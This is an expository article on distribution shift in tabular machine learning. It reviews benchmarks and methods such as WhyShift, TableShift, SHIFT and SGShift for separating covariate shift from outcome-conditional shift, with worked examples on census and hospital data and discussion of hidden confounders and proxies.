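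In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk based on joint work with the teams behind WhyShift and DISDE, Namkoong examined why DRO disappoints. In an analysis of 10,000 DRO models, the type of model, such as trees or neural networks, mattered most, and the choice of U had inconsistent effects across tasks. Researchers usually choose U for mathematical convenience, and the worst population in U didn't resemble any real state. On the health insurance task, training tree-based models on that population improved accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy.

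This is understandable if the relationship between features and outcomes has changed. A set U that allows only the covariates to change doesn't contain the target, while one that also allows the relationship to change is so large that training has to account for changes that will never happen. Namkoong tried a narrower set for the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, allowing changes only in the outcome and a few chosen covariates. Performance varied a great deal with the choice of covariates. To choose them well, an analyst needs to know something about how the target differs, and robust training is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

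### Places, periods and groups of people

WhyShift mostly compares places, and its few other comparisons give different results. When Liu and colleagues trained health insurance models on 2010 data from New York or California and applied them to later years in the same state, covariate shift was the main cause of all four large drops in performance. Four pairs from two states are too few to show that time generally has this effect, but they show that the result for places may not hold for changes over time.

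Groups of people within one dataset are another exception. Researchers often test models by training on one demographic group and applying them to another. Liu and colleagues did this with five widely used tabular datasets, taking the largest group (white men, in one case) as the source and the smallest (non-white women) as the target. They measured relative regret, which compares the source model's errors with those of the best model for the target:

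relative regret = (error of the source model in the target / error of the best model for the target) − 1.

The regret was small in all five datasets, from which Liu and colleagues infer that the relationship between features and outcomes is much the same across these demographic groups. In contrast, the model trained in California and applied in Puerto Rico made at least 2.7 times as many errors as the best possible model there.

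That inference is reasonable but indirect, because a model can make more errors in the target and still be the best model for it. If a group's employment rate falls from 90% to 70%, a model that predicts "employed" for everyone in the group has a large outcome term but no regret, since "employed" is still the best prediction.

Feng and colleagues' two examples fit the same pattern, although they used a different decomposition. Outcome-conditional shift dominated when their insurance model moved between states, and covariate shift dominated when their readmission model moved between groups of patients at one hospital. People in one hospital share doctors and admission rules, and people in one state share laws and a labor market. Records rarely contain these things, so it makes sense that outcome-conditional shift is larger when they change. But this explanation is based on only a handful of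 comparisons, and a change of treatment protocol could easily make outcome-conditional shift dominate within one hospital.

Businesses face both kinds of shift at once. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a model that predicted which customers would leave and became substantially less accurate when both the customers and their behavior changed. The researchers could keep updating the model because they continued to receive data from the new population, but the article notes that such data are often unavailable. Without outcomes from the target population, a shift cannot be decomposed, which limits what anyone can learn about how common each kind is. The published counts describe populations that were surveyed twice, which may differ from the ones in which companies use their models.

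### Changes in how common the outcome is

TableShift seems at first to contradict WhyShift. Across its 15 tasks, which range from predicting sepsis and diabetes to predicting loan repayment, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. Together, source accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy, which might seem to rule out a large outcome-conditional term.

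The change in how common the outcome is can come from either kind of shift, though. Suppose a population contains two equally large groups, and the outcome is "yes" for 80% of the first and 60% of the second. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time. Two different changes can reduce this to 62%:

| Change | Share in first group | "Yes" in first group | "Yes" in second group | Accuracy | Outcome term |
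|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% | none |
| Different mix | 10% | 80% | 60% | 62% | 0 points |
| Different relationship | 50% | 72% | 52% | 62% | 8 points |

In both cases, the share of "yes" falls by 8 points and so does accuracy. An analyst who knew only the change in the share of "yes" could predict the drop in accuracy perfectly, but couldn't tell which kind of shift had caused it. The move from California to Puerto Rico is a real example. The share of people earning more than $50,000 fell by about 30 points, and DISDE assigned 89% of the drop in accuracy to the outcome term.

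The 99% also doesn't show that TableShift's tasks involve label shift in the strict sense, where cases with a given outcome look the same in both populations. Gardner and colleagues write that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes, and that separating them was not the focus of their study. They also found that methods designed for label shift didn't remove the relationship between the drop and the change in how common the outcome was. This is only weak evidence against label shift, because the methods received no information about the target, including how common the outcome would be there.

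The two benchmarks also reach different conclusions about source accuracy because they compare different things. WhyShift fits a line to many models on one pair of populations. TableShift fits one to many models on all 15 tasks together, so differences in difficulty between tasks can produce most of the correlation. Here is an invented case with three models on each of two tasks:

| Model | Easy task, source | Easy task, target | Hard task, source | Hard task, target |
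|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 64% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 89% | 65% | 59% |
| C | 96% | 88% | 66% | 58% |

Across all six results, the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.99. Within each task it is −1, so the model that is best on the source is the worst on the target. The pooled line is therefore very helpful for roughly estimating a model's accuracy on a new population, but it would mislead someone choosing between models A, B and C.

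The populations differ too. Three of TableShift's tasks compare geographic regions, and the baseline model's drop was only 1.3 to 2.6 points in these tasks. None would have met WhyShift's 5-point minimum, although one predicts income and another uses similar survey data. TableShift's sources for these tasks combine several places, whereas each WhyShift source is a single state. A model trained on several places may rely less on relationships specific to one of them.

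### Shifts measured in standard deviations

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied data from two large replication projects, in which researchers at many sites repeated the same experiments. Consistent with WhyShift, they found that adjusting for covariates often isn't enough to explain why results differ between sites. But they also found that the size of the conditional shift could often be bounded by the size of the covariate shift, so sites with similar participants tended to have similar relationships between covariates and outcomes. This would be very useful because covariates are usually available before outcomes.

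The finding is compatible with large outcome terms because it holds only for standardized measures, which compare each shift with the normal variation in the quantity that shifted. Suppose an outcome equals 0.3 times a covariate plus a remainder that captures all other influences, and that the covariate and the remainder each have a standard deviation of 1. At a second site, the average covariate is 0.2 higher (the covariate shift) and the average remainder is 0.1 higher (the conditional shift). In standard deviations, the conditional shift is half as large as the covariate shift. But the covariate shift raises the average outcome by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the conditional shift raises it by 0.1, which is 62.5% of the total change.

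A covariate that predicts the outcome poorly can shift a lot without much effect, and more of the outcome then depends on unrecorded factors. With nine census features and an outcome such as income, a conditional shift that is small in standard deviations could still account for most of a model's drop in accuracy. The bound also describes what is typical of sites running the same experiment, so it might not hold between California and Puerto Rico, where the mix of people by sex and race is similar but incomes are very different.

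## Finding where the outcome relationship changed

The outcome term is an average, so it doesn't show which cases a change affected, and gains and losses can cancel. If a model's error rate rises by 10 points for half of the cases and falls by 10 points for the other half, the outcome term is zero. A small average drop can also hide a large drop in a small group. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. If the entire 2-point loss fell on a tenth of the patients, accuracy among them would be 20 points lower.

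Locating the change is also useful when the outcome term is large, because an analyst who knows which cases are affected can focus on repairing the model for those cases and leave it unchanged for the rest.

### The WhyShift region algorithm

Liu and colleagues propose a simple way to find the affected cases, which has four steps:

1. Weight the source and target samples to resemble the shared population, using the same weights as DISDE.
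2. Fit one model of the outcome, f_P, to the weighted source sample and another, f_Q, to the weighted target sample.
3. Pool the two weighted samples, calculate |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for each case, and fit a shallow decision tree that predicts this difference from the covariates.
4. Report the leaves of the tree (the groups of cases at the ends of its branches) where the predicted difference is at least b, a threshold that the analyst chooses.

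Without the weights, the two models might differ only because each fits best where its own cases are common. Taking the absolute difference keeps rises and falls from cancelling out, since a rise of 10 points and a fall of 10 points both count as 10.

An ordinary decision tree suits step 3 because it splits the data to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Liu and colleagues show that this is the same as making the average differences in the two branches as far apart as possible. Suppose four equally large groups have differences of 2, 4, 28 and 30 points, with a total variance of 170. Separating the first two groups from the last two leaves a variance of only 1 within the branches, while pairing 2 with 30 and 4 with 28 leaves all 170. The tree therefore makes the first split, which isolates the groups where the relationship changed most.

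The algorithm does not use the model whose performance dropped. For a yes-or-no outcome, that model's error rate among people with identical covariates rises or falls by exactly the difference between the outcome's true probabilities in the two distributions. The algorithm may therefore report a region where the model now makes fewer errors, so an analyst should check the model's losses there.

### The region found between California and Puerto Rico

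Liu and colleagues tried the algorithm on their income task, with California as the source and Puerto Rico as the target. They used XGBoost for the outcome models and found the largest differences among college-educated people in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education. The full rules for the region also restrict it to women aged 31 or over who work between 34.5 and 49.5 hours a week.

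With a neural network, the region was college-educated women aged 39 or over who work more than 35.5 hours a week, whatever their occupation. Both analyses used data from the same two populations, so the regions differ because of the fitted models, not because of anything in Puerto Rico. Education and full-time work appear in both regions, which makes them more credible than the occupations or the exact ages.

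The region the algorithm reports also depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Suppose that moving from California to Puerto Rico divides everyone's odds of earning more than $50,000 by four. Someone with a 60% chance in California would have a 27% chance in Puerto Rico, a fall of 33 points. Someone with a 10% chance would fall to 3%, a fall of only 7 points. The algorithm would report a region of workers who tend to be well paid, even though everyone's odds had changed by the same factor. College graduates in management and law fit that description, so the result doesn't show that something specific happened to them.

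The region was useful for choosing which data to collect. Liu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 20,000 Californians, then retrained each with 250 additional people from Puerto Rico, drawn either at random from the whole Puerto Rican sample or only from the region. Adding people from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more. The same was true when they added 100, 200 or 300 people. The paper shows these accuracies only in a bar chart, without exact values or any measure of uncertainty, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

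The comparison also doesn't account for the labeled target cases, meaning cases with known outcomes, that the algorithm needs before it can find a region. An analyst who already has those labels could add them to the training data, so a fair comparison would test whether 250 more labels from the region then help more than 250 more random ones. Liu and colleagues call the case study a "(heuristic) vignette" meant to encourage better methods, and do not present it as rigorous science. The case study also led them to consider English proficiency as a missing feature.

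### Differences caused by noise

Two fitted models will differ even if the two populations are identical. Suppose half of the people in every group are employed in both populations, and each model in effect estimates a group's rate from 50 people. Each estimate will typically be off by about 7 points, and the average absolute difference between the two models' estimates will be about 8 points. Averaging over many groups doesn't reduce this figure, because absolute differences can't cancel. With a threshold of 5 points, the algorithm would report a change in the relationship nearly everywhere.

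One way to measure this noise is to run the algorithm on two random samples from the source, with the second as small as the target sample. Any region it reports is a false alarm, and the differences within that region show how high the threshold needs to be. Noise can't explain the whole result for Puerto Rico, where the share earning more than $50,000 was 30 points lower than in California, but it could have affected the region's boundaries.

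The problem is worst when target labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues found that boosted trees easily overfitted the target sample in their data-collection experiment, so they used random forests instead. They also suggest a variant that doesn't need a target model. It fits f_P as before, then trains a model on weighted target cases to predict |Y − f_P(x)|, the distance between the actual outcome and the source model's prediction.

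This variant avoids one source of noise but confuses a changed relationship with an unpredictable outcome. For example, one group's employment rate might be 50% in both populations, while another's rises from 10% in the source to 40% in the target. If f_P is accurate, the average distance in the target is 0.50 for the first group, where nothing changed, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 for the second. Subtracting the average distance in the source, which is 0.50 for the first group and 0.18 for the second, would correct this, leaving 0 and 0.24.

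### Testing for a badly affected subgroup

Searching through many subgroups also produces false positives. If an analyst tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, about five will look significant by chance. A decision tree considers thousands of possible subgroups, and the one it selects will usually look worse than it is.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) report in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* that testing small neighborhoods of similar cases one by one tends to fail on high-dimensional data such as streams of images. They propose instead using conformal prediction, which gives a model's outputs a guaranteed error rate. They aim to find cases affected by any change in the data, including covariate shift.

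Singh and colleagues use a method called SHIFT to search for subgroups where performance dropped. The analyst first sets ε, the smallest share of each population that a subgroup must make up to matter, and τ, the smallest rise in loss that matters. In the insurance study described below, both were 5%. These thresholds keep the method from flagging trivial changes, and fixing them in advance prevents the analyst from adjusting them until something looks significant.

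The first stage tests whether any subgroup is badly affected. For outcome-conditional shift, the null hypothesis is that every subgroup A of sufficient size satisfies

E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X in A] ≤ τ.

The method can test whether any subgroup has a positive total excess over τ without checking each subgroup. Adding a case whose conditional loss rose by more than τ increases this total, and adding any other case reduces it or leaves it unchanged. The best candidate is therefore the set of cases with R_Q(x) − R_P(x) > τ. In the opening example, with a τ of 5 points, this would be the half of the population whose error rate rose by 10 points.

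Nobody knows the true conditional losses, so the method estimates them on one part of the data, uses the estimates to choose a candidate subgroup, and tests that subgroup on the other part. Noise in the first part may determine who is in the subgroup, but the same noise won't recur in the second. Because the method tests only one subgroup there, the search doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. The test uses debiased estimates, which correct for errors in the fitted models. In one simulation with no outcome-conditional shift, a version without this correction wrongly reported one.

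Singh and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen 5% in large samples if the fitted models are accurate enough. That limit applies to each test separately. SHIFT runs a similar test for covariate shift, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the first stage can reach 10%.

In a simulation with ten covariates, Singh and colleagues changed the outcome relationship only for cases with an extreme value of the first covariate, which made up 7.8% of the data. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two existing tests based on kernels, which measure the similarity between cases. Each population had 2,000 cases, so only about 156 were in the affected subgroup. Since even SHIFT missed the change nearly half the time, a negative result from a sample of this size is weak evidence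 that the relationship stayed the same. The researchers recommend setting ε high enough that a subgroup contains at least 100 cases.

### From a subgroup to an explanation

If the first stage finds a badly affected subgroup, the second stage looks for variables that could explain it. For each candidate set of variables, SHIFT constructs a shift confined to that set. It defines outcome shifts as in Feng and colleagues' method, which keeps each person's old risk as an input.

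Keeping the old risk also avoids the scale problem that affected the region in Puerto Rico. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the log-odds of a loss change from x₁ + 0.5x₂ to x₁ + x₂. Only the coefficient of x₂ changes, but the change in probability also depends on x₁, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 50% more than one of 95%. Explaining the difference in probabilities directly would therefore wrongly implicate x₁. The old risk and x₂ are enough to calculate the new risk.

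The null hypothesis is now that the candidate explains the damage, meaning that no sufficiently large subgroup has a loss more than τ above what the candidate predicts. SHIFT reports every candidate that the test does not reject. If one of the candidates is the true shift, the method will miss it at most 5% of the time in large samples. There is no similar limit on how many wrong candidates it reports. With little data, it may reject none, so a long list may just reflect a small sample.

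In a simulation with four covariates, Singh and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of the first on the outcome and slightly reduced the effect of the second. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. Using SHIFT, they found only the first covariate as an explanation. A regression with separate coefficients for each population identified both, which correctly describes what changed but is less useful for finding what harmed the model.

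### Insurance and hospital readmission

Singh and colleagues then studied how the accuracy of a neural network that predicts whether people have public health insurance changed between Nebraska and Louisiana. The data covered about 3,200 people from Nebraska and 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in the subgroup found by the outcome test. This subgroup contained half of the people in the Louisiana data, including people who were unemployed or whose parents were not in the labor force.

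The second stage reported one of five categories of variable, demographics, as an explanation. Feng and colleagues had found that income was clearly the most important variable for the same pair of states, but SHIFT's demographic category doesn't include income. The two studies used different models and different criteria. Feng and colleagues scored how well each variable reproduced the whole pattern of changes in loss, while SHIFT tests whether any large subgroup remains badly affected after a candidate shift. The categories also differ in size. Demographics contains 15 of the 34 variables, including age, sex and marital status, while employment contains only seven. A larger set can reproduce more kinds of change, so the result doesn't show that any particular demographic variable was responsible.

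They used this finding to make a targeted repair. A new model took the original prediction and the demographic variables as inputs, and they applied it only to the affected subgroup. They compared it with retraining on all variables for everyone. The table gives each version's AUC as a percentage, which is the chance that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one:

| Version | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the move | Subgroup harmed by full retraining |
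|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted repair | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted repair did at least as well in every column, but the evidence that it is better is modest. The 95% confidence intervals for everyone overlap (71.0 to 75.0 for full retraining and 72.8 to 76.8 for the targeted repair). In the last column, the intervals are much wider (24.6 to 59.2 and 46.8 to 83.6). That column also favors the targeted repair because Singh and colleagues chose its subgroup by using SHIFT to find people for whom the fully retrained model did badly. They did not report a corresponding subgroup for the targeted repair. A clearer advantage of the targeted repair is that it can't harm anyone outside the subgroup it applies to, since their predictions stay the same.

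Their other study gives stronger evidence that the method can find a real cause. A model that predicts readmission for heart failure patients lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT's covariate test found a subgroup, 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The number of emergency department visits was the top explanation for both covariate shift and outcome-conditional shift.

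That combination suggested a change in the variable's definition. If one hospital counts visits differently, the distribution of the counts will differ, and so will the risk of readmission at any given count. Singh and colleagues checked how the data was extracted and found that the hospitals counted visits differently. After they corrected this, the covariate test was no longer significant.

### Learning a correction from few target labels

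Another way to cope with scarce target labels is to avoid fitting a separate target model. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, object that WhyShift's two models accumulate errors. Even if the relationship changed for only one or two features, the difference between two noisy models will usually involve many more. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model fixed and learns only a correction to it:

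g(average outcome in the target at x) = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_Kx_K.

Here h is the source model's prediction, and g is the scale on which it predicts, such as log-odds. The method chooses the coefficients δ by minimizing the loss on target cases plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are those whose relationship with the outcome appears to have changed.

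This requires less data because the correction can be simple even when the full relationship is complicated. If the formula is right and some standard conditions hold, the squared error of the coefficients is at most proportional to

(number of features that changed) × log(K) / (number of target cases).

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 candidate features to 100 only doubles this limit. This slow growth depends on the assumption that few features changed. A correction of this form could miss a change confined to an unusual combination of features, although analysts can add interactions.

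A poor source model can also make the results misleading. Suppose the source model underestimates older people's employment equally in both populations. The correction will then include age, although the relationship hasn't changed. Lyu and colleagues therefore offer a version with two corrections, one shared by both populations and one for the target alone. It penalizes the shared correction less, so that correction tends to capture the errors common to both populations.

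A third version limits false discoveries by adding a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no connection of their own to the outcome. If a feature's coefficient is no larger than its copy's, the coefficient is probably noise. Lyu and colleagues report that, in tests where they had made the alterations themselves, SGShift identified altered features much more accurately than earlier methods. They also applied it to medical data and found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalization for COVID-19 after the Omicron variant appeared, which agrees with the medical literature.

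These methods identify features rather than groups of people. An analyst might learn from SGShift that the role of age has changed, but would still have to work out the ages at which the original model now does worse.

### Subgroups that explain a change in predictions

ShapShift, the decision-tree method by Bewley and colleagues, explains changes in a model's predictions without needing target labels, but it can't detect outcome-conditional shift. It can help a bank find out why its model is approving more loans, but not whether those loans are riskier than they used to be.

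An explanation in terms of subgroups can depend heavily on the choice of tree. For a model made of many trees, Bewley and colleagues analyze each tree separately. The subgroups in one tree can't account for the whole change, because the model's average prediction within a leaf may also differ between the populations. The researchers call the contribution of these differences the unexplained part and choose the tree that minimizes it. In a random forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumors are malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change, depending on the tree.

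For a neural network, the method grows a new tree to stand in for the model. In a test on diabetes data, growing the tree by the usual rule, which groups cases with similar predictions, left 73% of the change unexplained. A rule that instead keeps the average prediction within each leaf as similar as possible across the two populations left 8.1% unexplained. Across 250 pairs of US census populations that differed in state, year or both, eight-leaf trees left an average of less than 6% unexplained for every kind of model.

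Even when a tree leaves little unexplained, there may be other good explanations. When two features are correlated, splitting on either may work almost equally well, and a few different cases in the sample can decide which one the tree uses first, which then changes every later split. The regions found by WhyShift's trees have the same weakness. Refitting the tree to resampled data shows which conditions recur, and an analyst can trust those more than the exact boundaries of one region. Bewley and colleagues also warn that a stand-in tree may rely heavily on a feature that the neural network doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with others in the data.

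## Missing variables as a cause of apparent outcome-conditional shift

Finding where the relationship changed doesn't explain why it changed. The outcome may arise in the same way in both populations, but the populations may differ in something the records leave out. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why outcome-conditional shift is so common in tabular data. If they are right, recording the missing variable could repair a model without any outcomes from the target population. But that effort could be wasted if the cause is something else, such as a new law.

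### How a hidden variable changes the recorded relationship

Let U be a hidden variable, meaning one that affects the outcome but isn't among the recorded covariates. Among people with the same covariates x, the chance of each outcome is an average over the values of U:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_u P(Y | X = x, U = u) × P(U = u | X = x).

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) starts from the same equation. The left side can change even if P(Y | X, U) is the same in both populations, because the distribution of U among people with the same record may differ.

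Suppose the outcome is having a job, and U is a trade certificate that the survey didn't ask about. Here is one group of people whose records are all the same:

| Quantity | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a certificate | 20% | 60% |
| Employed, among those without one | 30% | 30% |
| Employed, among those with one | 70% | 70% |
| Employed, whole group | 38% | 54% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "not employed" | 62% | 46% |
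| Accuracy of a model that sees the certificate | 70% | 70% |

The employment rate of the whole group is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38% in the source and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 54% in the target. Without certificate data, the most accurate model in the source predicts "not employed" for everyone, and its accuracy is 16 points lower in the target. All 16 points are counted in the outcome term, although the employment rates of people with and without certificates are the same in both populations. A model with certificate data predicts "employed" only for people who have a certificate, and is right 70% of the time in both populations.

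Recording the certificate also changes how a decomposition classifies the original model's drop. In both populations, that model's error rate is 30% among people without a certificate and 70% among people with one. So when the analyst includes certificates among the covariates, the outcome term is zero and the covariate term is 16 points. The drop is the same size because the model still ignores certificates. Cai and colleagues' method allows this analysis because it can use variables that the model doesn't.

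When U is a yes-or-no variable, the change in the recorded relationship is a product:

change in P(Y = 1 | x) = (change in the share with U) × (difference that U makes to the outcome).

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The product is zero if the variable is equally common in both populations, and close to zero if it hardly matters for the outcome, even when the other factor is large. Both factors refer to people with the same record. If certificates are more common in the target only because the target has more older people, and age is recorded, then the relationship given age doesn't change. Conversely, the relationship given age can change even when certificates are equally common overall, if they are held mostly by young people in one population and by old people in the other.

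### Education and English proficiency

The comparison between West Virginia and Maryland directly tests this mechanism, because Cai and colleagues created the hidden variable by withholding education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. The outcome term was 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 1, and the covariate terms were 0.8 and 1.4 points. The outcome term therefore accounted for about three quarters of the drop, as expected if education was the main difference.

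This shows that leaving out one ordinary variable can produce a large outcome term. It doesn't show how often that happens, since the researchers chose a variable they knew would matter. Education also helps predict employment within a single state, so restoring it would have raised accuracy in Maryland somewhat even if the two states had been equally educated. The rise in Maryland's accuracy from 61% to 70% therefore doesn't measure how much of the shift was removed by restoring education.

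Liu and colleagues tried the harder task of guessing an unknown missing variable. Their search for affected cases between California and Puerto Rico had pointed to educated people in fields such as management and law. They reasoned that these jobs require communication, and that Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish while Californian employers mostly use English. English proficiency wasn't in the income dataset, so they went back to the Census Bureau's survey and added it. The drop in accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The accuracies in their charts give slightly different drops, of 9.6 and 1.8 points:

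| Version of the model | California | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| English proficiency added | 81.5% | 79.7% |

The new feature made almost no difference in California. That fits the mechanism, because a variable can matter a great deal for the people it affects but have little effect on overall accuracy where those people are rare. In the certificate example, if only 1% of people in the source held a certificate, including that variable would raise accuracy there by just 0.4 points.

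Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing feature "may be one cause" of the shift. They also suggest that the relationship is roughly similar in the two places once the model includes English proficiency. This second claim is hard to accept, because the improved model is right 80% of the time in Puerto Rico, while always predicting "below $50,000" is right about 89% of the time. The model therefore makes almost twice as many errors as that rule. Either the relationship still differs a good deal, or California has too few people like those in Puerto Rico for the model to learn it well. The drop in accuracy between the two places is now small, but incomes in Puerto Rico are easier to predict, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the relationship is similar.

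Liu and colleagues then added English proficiency to models trained in California and applied in South Dakota, and found no significant improvement. This is a useful control because a feature that made income models better everywhere should have helped there too. The result also fits the product formula if English proficiency differs little between similar people in California and South Dakota. A feature that improves a model for one target may therefore do nothing for another, so an analyst has to know something about the particular target to choose a feature.

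### Proxies for a hidden variable

Often nobody can record U itself, but another variable carries information about it. Such a variable is a proxy. Suppose the survey didn't ask about certificates but did ask whether people own professional tools, and that the answer matches certificate status for 90% of people, with or without a certificate, in both populations. The employment rates are then:

| People in the group | Source | Target |
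|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 54% |
| With tools | 58% | 67% |
| Without tools | 31% | 36% |

The relationship still changes, but by 5 to 9 points instead of 16. A model that predicts "employed" only for people with tools is right 66% of the time in both populations. This can work even if owning tools doesn't help anyone get a job.

In *When Shifts Happen*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues explain in general terms why such variables help. They study a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both the covariates and the outcome. For example, a region's economy may affect people's occupations as well as their incomes within each occupation. If the confounder differs between two populations, the covariates, the outcome and the relationship between them can all change together. The authors define an informative covariate as one that neither causes the outcome nor results from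 it, but still helps to predict it when the other covariates are known. Adding such covariates moves part of the shift out of the relationship between covariates and outcome and into the covariates, which the model takes as input. In a simulation with one hidden confounder, prediction error in new populations fell as they added noisy proxies for the confounder, up to a total of 20.

This works only if the proxy's connection to the hidden variable is stable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) examines when proxies help and when they do harm, using a simple model:

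Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, W = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

Here C₁ and C₂ cause the outcome, C₁ is hidden, and W is the proxy. Suppose that both causes and both noise terms are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂, and its average squared error is 2. The best prediction from C₂ and W together is 1.5C₂ + 0.5W, with an error of 1.5. These are the errors when someone applies the two rules unchanged to different targets:

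| Target | Error using C₂ alone | Error using C₂ and W |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise in W triples in size | 2 | 3.5 |

The proxy is most useful when the hidden cause shifts, because it partly reveals the shift. When the proxy itself becomes noisier, the model relies on it too much and would do better without it. An analyst who doesn't know which change to expect can't tell from the source data alone whether to include the proxy.

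A proxy can also fail to distinguish between values of the hidden variable that can lead to different outcomes. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) assumes that the populations differ only because of an unobserved confounder (latent shift). It addresses the case where several values of that confounder produce the same proxy distribution. For instance, if plumbers and electricians own tools equally often, asking about tools won't show that the target population has more electricians, who may find work more easily. Because proxies are often costly to obtain, for example from experts, the paper also looks for the cases in which they would be most informative.

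### Evidence for hidden confounding in real tables

Abbavaram and colleagues go further and argue that hidden confounding explains why methods designed to find one stable relationship across populations do no better than ordinary training. In the abstract of the published paper, *When Shift Happens*, they write that under such shifts, models need to learn relationships specific to each population instead of relying only on stable ones.

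In the certificate example, the best prediction without certificate data is "not employed" in the source and "employed" in the target. Learning to change the prediction requires outcomes from the target and raises accuracy there only from 46% to 54%, whereas recording certificates would raise it to 70%.

Their theorem is more general. It concerns the mutual information between a model's predictions, Ŷ, and the actual outcomes in the pooled data. Let E record which population a case comes from, and let φ(X) be the features that the model computes from the covariates. The theorem has two assumptions. The hidden confounder must affect both X and Y, and either X must cause Y or Y must cause X. It then states that

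I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right measures how much the features reveal about the outcome within each population. The other term measures how much information in the features the final prediction does not use. If this is correct, the only ways to improve predictions are to find features that are more informative within populations and to use them fully.

However, the equation doesn't hold in general under these assumptions. The exact identity has another term on the right, I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X)), which measures how much the features account for differences in the outcome between populations. The proof removes this term by arguing from the causal graph that it can be neither positive nor negative, but each argument can fail. Suppose U occurs in 10% of one population and 90% of another of the same size, and both X and Y match U almost perfectly. Predictions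 from X then recover nearly all of the 1 bit of information in Y, but the theorem gives only about 0.47 bits. The missing half arises because X, as a good proxy for U, also detects differences between the populations.

The evidence from real data has problems too. In 2025, Abbavaram and colleagues analyzed eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, covering subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps. They found changes in the covariates, in the outcome, in the covariates given the outcome and in the outcome given the covariates, and took these as signs of hidden confounding. For seven of the eight datasets, their estimate of the change in the outcome given the covariates, I(Y; E | X), was between 1.88 and 2.13. But TableShift consists of binary classification tasks, as *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes, so I(Y; E | X) cannot exceed 1 bit.

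Their other estimates suggest much smaller values. Mutual information obeys the identity

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).

For the income data, the three estimates on the right give 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147, or about 0.10, while the direct estimate was 2.06. For unemployment, they give about 0.02 instead of 2.01. These smaller figures may also be inaccurate, but they show that the direct estimates can't support any conclusion about how large the shifts are.

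Even accurate estimates wouldn't identify the cause, because all four distributions can change when a hidden confounder shifts or when a new law is combined with an aging population. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible confounders for each dataset. For food stamps, the list included local economic conditions and state policies on public assistance. These are reasonable hypotheses, but nobody measured the variables or tested whether they account for the changes. Cai and colleagues' experiment with education and Liu and colleagues' experiment with English proficiency are better evidence because each team added the variable and observed what happened.

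### Language-model embeddings as added knowledge

Zeng and colleagues used a language model, hoping that what it had learned in training would help compensate for missing variables without the need to collect them. They turned each census record into text, with a description of the prediction task and a sentence of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" for every feature. The language model converted this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings from one state and applied it to another.

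They did this for all 7,650 pairs of states in their three census tasks. For each method, they counted how often it was the best, considering only pairs in which the winner led by more than 1 point. Their score was macro F1, which gives both outcomes equal weight however common they are. The network using embeddings won the following shares of these pairs against methods that used the original features:

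| Task | No training on target cases | Further training on 32 target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Health insurance | 45% | 56% |

For health insurance, embeddings alone made neural networks worse in the 500 pairs with the largest outcome terms. Further training on 32 people from the target raised the average score in those pairs by 5.4 points and put the network 2.2 points ahead of boosted trees. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs for that task was 1.2 points, so the extra training was most helpful in pairs with large changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome.

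The comparison slightly favors the embeddings, because the boosted trees didn't train on those 32 people. Every method also used another 32 target cases to choose its settings, bringing the total to 64. Zeng and colleagues also tried using all 64 to choose settings. Using half of them for training instead worked clearly better for health insurance and same address, but made little difference for income.

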